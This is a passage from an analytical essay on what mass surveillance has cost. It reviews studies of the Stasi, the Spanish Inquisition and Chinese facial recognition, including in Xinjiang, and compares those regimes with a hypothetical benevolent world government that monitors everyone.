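The result for self-employment is less certain than the others because it narrowly failed some of the stricter statistical tests. The results also depend heavily on the method. In a simple comparison of all counties, people who had lived among more informers were slightly more trusting, and the relationship turned negative only when Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties. They suggest that the Stasi may have put more informers in places with more trust and better economic prospects. That is plausible, but the study's conclusion depends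 on the borders being as arbitrary as they appear.

The evidence on invention is weaker. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), an earlier version of the study, used a different method for patents and found that counties with more informers had fewer per person in the 1990s and 2000s. The 2019 version does not include patents among its main results. Estimates also changed between versions. IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, a summary of the earlier version, reports that abolishing all the spying would have raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. The later version found a much larger effect, but on people's intention to vote rather than on turnout. The Stasi probably damaged trust and incomes, and may have reduced invention.

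Cameras might do less harm than the Stasi did, because part of the harm probably came from who was watching. An East German who found out about an informer might learn that it was a close friend, and a neck camera would not involve that kind of betrayal. The Stasi also ruined people's careers, kept suspected critics from going to university and often punished their families, which a kind singleton would not do. Lichter and colleagues found that lower education was a main reason for the lower incomes. They think distrust made people invest less in their education, but exclusion from university may explain some of it too.

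The true harm could also be greater than these estimates, because comparing heavily watched counties with slightly less watched ones misses any that the Stasi did equally to everyone. If fear of the Stasi made all East Germans a little less inventive, for example, the estimates would not include that loss.

The harm seems to fade once the surveillance ends. It was smaller among people born in 1974 or later, who spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

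### The Inquisition's long shadow

Religious persecution in Spain may have had much longer-lasting effects. Mauricio Drelichman, Jordi Vidal-Robert and Hans-Joachim Voth (2021) collected records of 67,521 trials that the Spanish Inquisition held between 1480 and 1820. They measured how persistently the Inquisition had been active in each municipality and compared this with life there today. Spain lacks good income figures for many small places, so they estimated income from satellite measurements of the brightness of lights at night.

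Parts of Spain where the Inquisition persecuted more people have lower incomes, less education and less trust today. Drelichman and colleagues estimate that Spain's annual output would be about 4.1 per cent higher, or 811 euros per person, if the Inquisition had never existed. The relationship remained when they allowed for historical measures of wealth and religiosity, in case the Inquisition had concentrated on places that were already poor or especially devout. The Inquisition also funded itself partly by confiscating property, which gave it a reason to target richer places.

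This is less convincing than the German comparison, because no arbitrary border separated similar places, and many other events could have affected the towns over two centuries. The Inquisition also killed people, drove others abroad and ruined families, many of them educated descendants of converted Jews. These losses might have made their towns poorer even if nobody who remained was afraid to think.

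The Inquisition resembled total monitoring in one respect. It relied on secret denunciations, so a careless remark to a servant could lead to a trial years later. But it punished beliefs, so the Spanish evidence is most relevant to a singleton that forbids ideas, for instance by banning research that might lead to a superintelligence. Even such a ban would cover far fewer ideas than the Inquisition did.

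### "AI-tocracy"

Modern China does not easily fit the expectation that surveillance stifles invention. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examined 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 and records of nearly 3 million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology.

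Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduced unrest, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day than in the rain. Good weather was followed by more unrest in places that had bought little of the technology, but it produced less unrest in places that had bought a lot. This is better evidence than a comparison of protests before and after the purchases, because local officials cannot control the weather. It shows that fewer people protested, not that they were happier with the government.

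The companies that supplied the technology became more innovative. In the two years after winning a contract, they produced about 49 per cent more software than before, including products for private customers. They were also more likely to export. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other, because the technology protects the regime, which then pays for better technology.

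A police force with thousands of cameras collects an enormous number of pictures of faces, which developers need to train facial recognition software. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that censorship and control may make researchers less creative, but surveillance gives them data that their foreign competitors lack. In the paper's account, China's chance of leading the world in AI depends on which effect is stronger.

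Some evidence also points to harm. Yanfeng Zheng and Qinyu Wang (2020) studied Chinese inventors after Google left mainland China in 2010 and the authorities blocked it. The inventors drew on a narrower range of existing technology, and their inventions were worth less.

These findings are compatible. A state can speed up invention in the fields it pays for while slowing it in others. The Soviet Union, for example, built excellent rockets but poor computers. One would also expect a surveillance state to do best in facial recognition. The 49 per cent figure counts pieces of software and does not measure their originality. The study refutes the claim that close monitoring always prevents innovation, but it does not show how monitoring affects fields in which the government has no interest.

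### State surveillance and Chinese innovation since then

China has continued to advance. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one widely used test of general knowledge shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. In 2025 the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, placed China tenth in its annual innovation ranking, China's first appearance in the top ten.

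This makes it hard to argue that a heavily monitored society must stagnate within a few decades. But China's AI researchers read foreign papers, many have studied or worked abroad, and the basic design of their language models came from an American company. Their government also supports them partly because it wants to catch up with the United States. These are benefits of a multipolar world, and a single world power would have to replace them.

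The nearest thing to total monitoring is probably the system police built in Xinjiang, a region in western China where many Uyghurs and other Muslims live. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that officers there used to record and investigate people. The system flagged behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity, avoiding the front door or seldom talking to neighbours. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the mass detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity.

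Bostrom's Panopticon would also have software flag odd behaviour for officers to follow up. The authorities in Xinjiang had aims that were far from benevolent, since they treated ordinary religious and private life as a threat. But a kinder ruler's software would also have to look for unusual behaviour, and innocent people often do unusual things.

The Chinese government has since put some limits on the technology. Rules that took effect in June 2025 ban installing facial-recognition equipment in private spaces such as hotel rooms and public toilets, and bar businesses from insisting on facial recognition when another way of checking identity would do. The rules allow the equipment in public places where public security requires it, and they restrain companies and landlords much more than the police.

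Democracies use similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), on how AI systems enable authoritarianism, cites research on preemptive repression in Xinjiang alongside the British government's 2025 announcement that police would use live facial recognition to catch "high-harm offenders". In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces and counted ten false alerts, or about one in 300,000. At that rate, scanning everyone in the world once a day would produce about 28,000 false alerts daily. A singleton would also have to recognise plotters whom nobody had ever suspected, which is much harder than comparing faces with a list of people the police already want, as London's cameras do.

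### Stolen ideas and bad rulers

All these states had neighbours that were richer, freer or better armed, and they took a great deal from them. The Stasi, for example, not only watched East Germans but also ran agents who stole industrial secrets in West Germany. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson (2020) matched the flow of stolen information with the productivity of East German industries. They estimate that without the spying, the productivity gap between the two countries would have been 6.3 percentage points larger at the end of the Cold War. East Germany's economic record therefore makes central control look somewhat better than it was.

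Outsiders also helped correct scientific errors. In 1948 the Soviet government effectively banned genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes existed. Biologists abroad later discovered the structure of DNA, and Soviet physicists who followed their work pressed for the ban to end. Lysenko lost his influence in the mid-1960s. If a world government had backed him, there might have been no foreign geneticists to prove him wrong.

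Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns cut itself off more fully from the outside world. From the 1630s the government forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and admitted only a few foreign traders, while households in groups of about five had to answer for one another's behaviour. The country had more than two centuries of peace, growing cities and widespread literacy, so isolation and mutual surveillance did not stop all development. Even during its isolation, Japan learned some Western medicine and astronomy from Dutch books. But it fell far behind in steam power and weapons. American warships arrived in 1853, and within twenty years a new government had abolished the old domains and opened a railway.

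For these reasons, the historical cases probably understate how badly a singleton could stagnate, though they probably overstate how cruel it would be. The Stasi watched people to keep a party in power, the Inquisition to enforce a faith, and the police in Xinjiang to subdue a minority. None was mainly trying to prevent mass murder, and all punished people for harmless opinions. Since surveillance and punishment nearly always came together, researchers have had little chance to measure the effects of surveillance alone.
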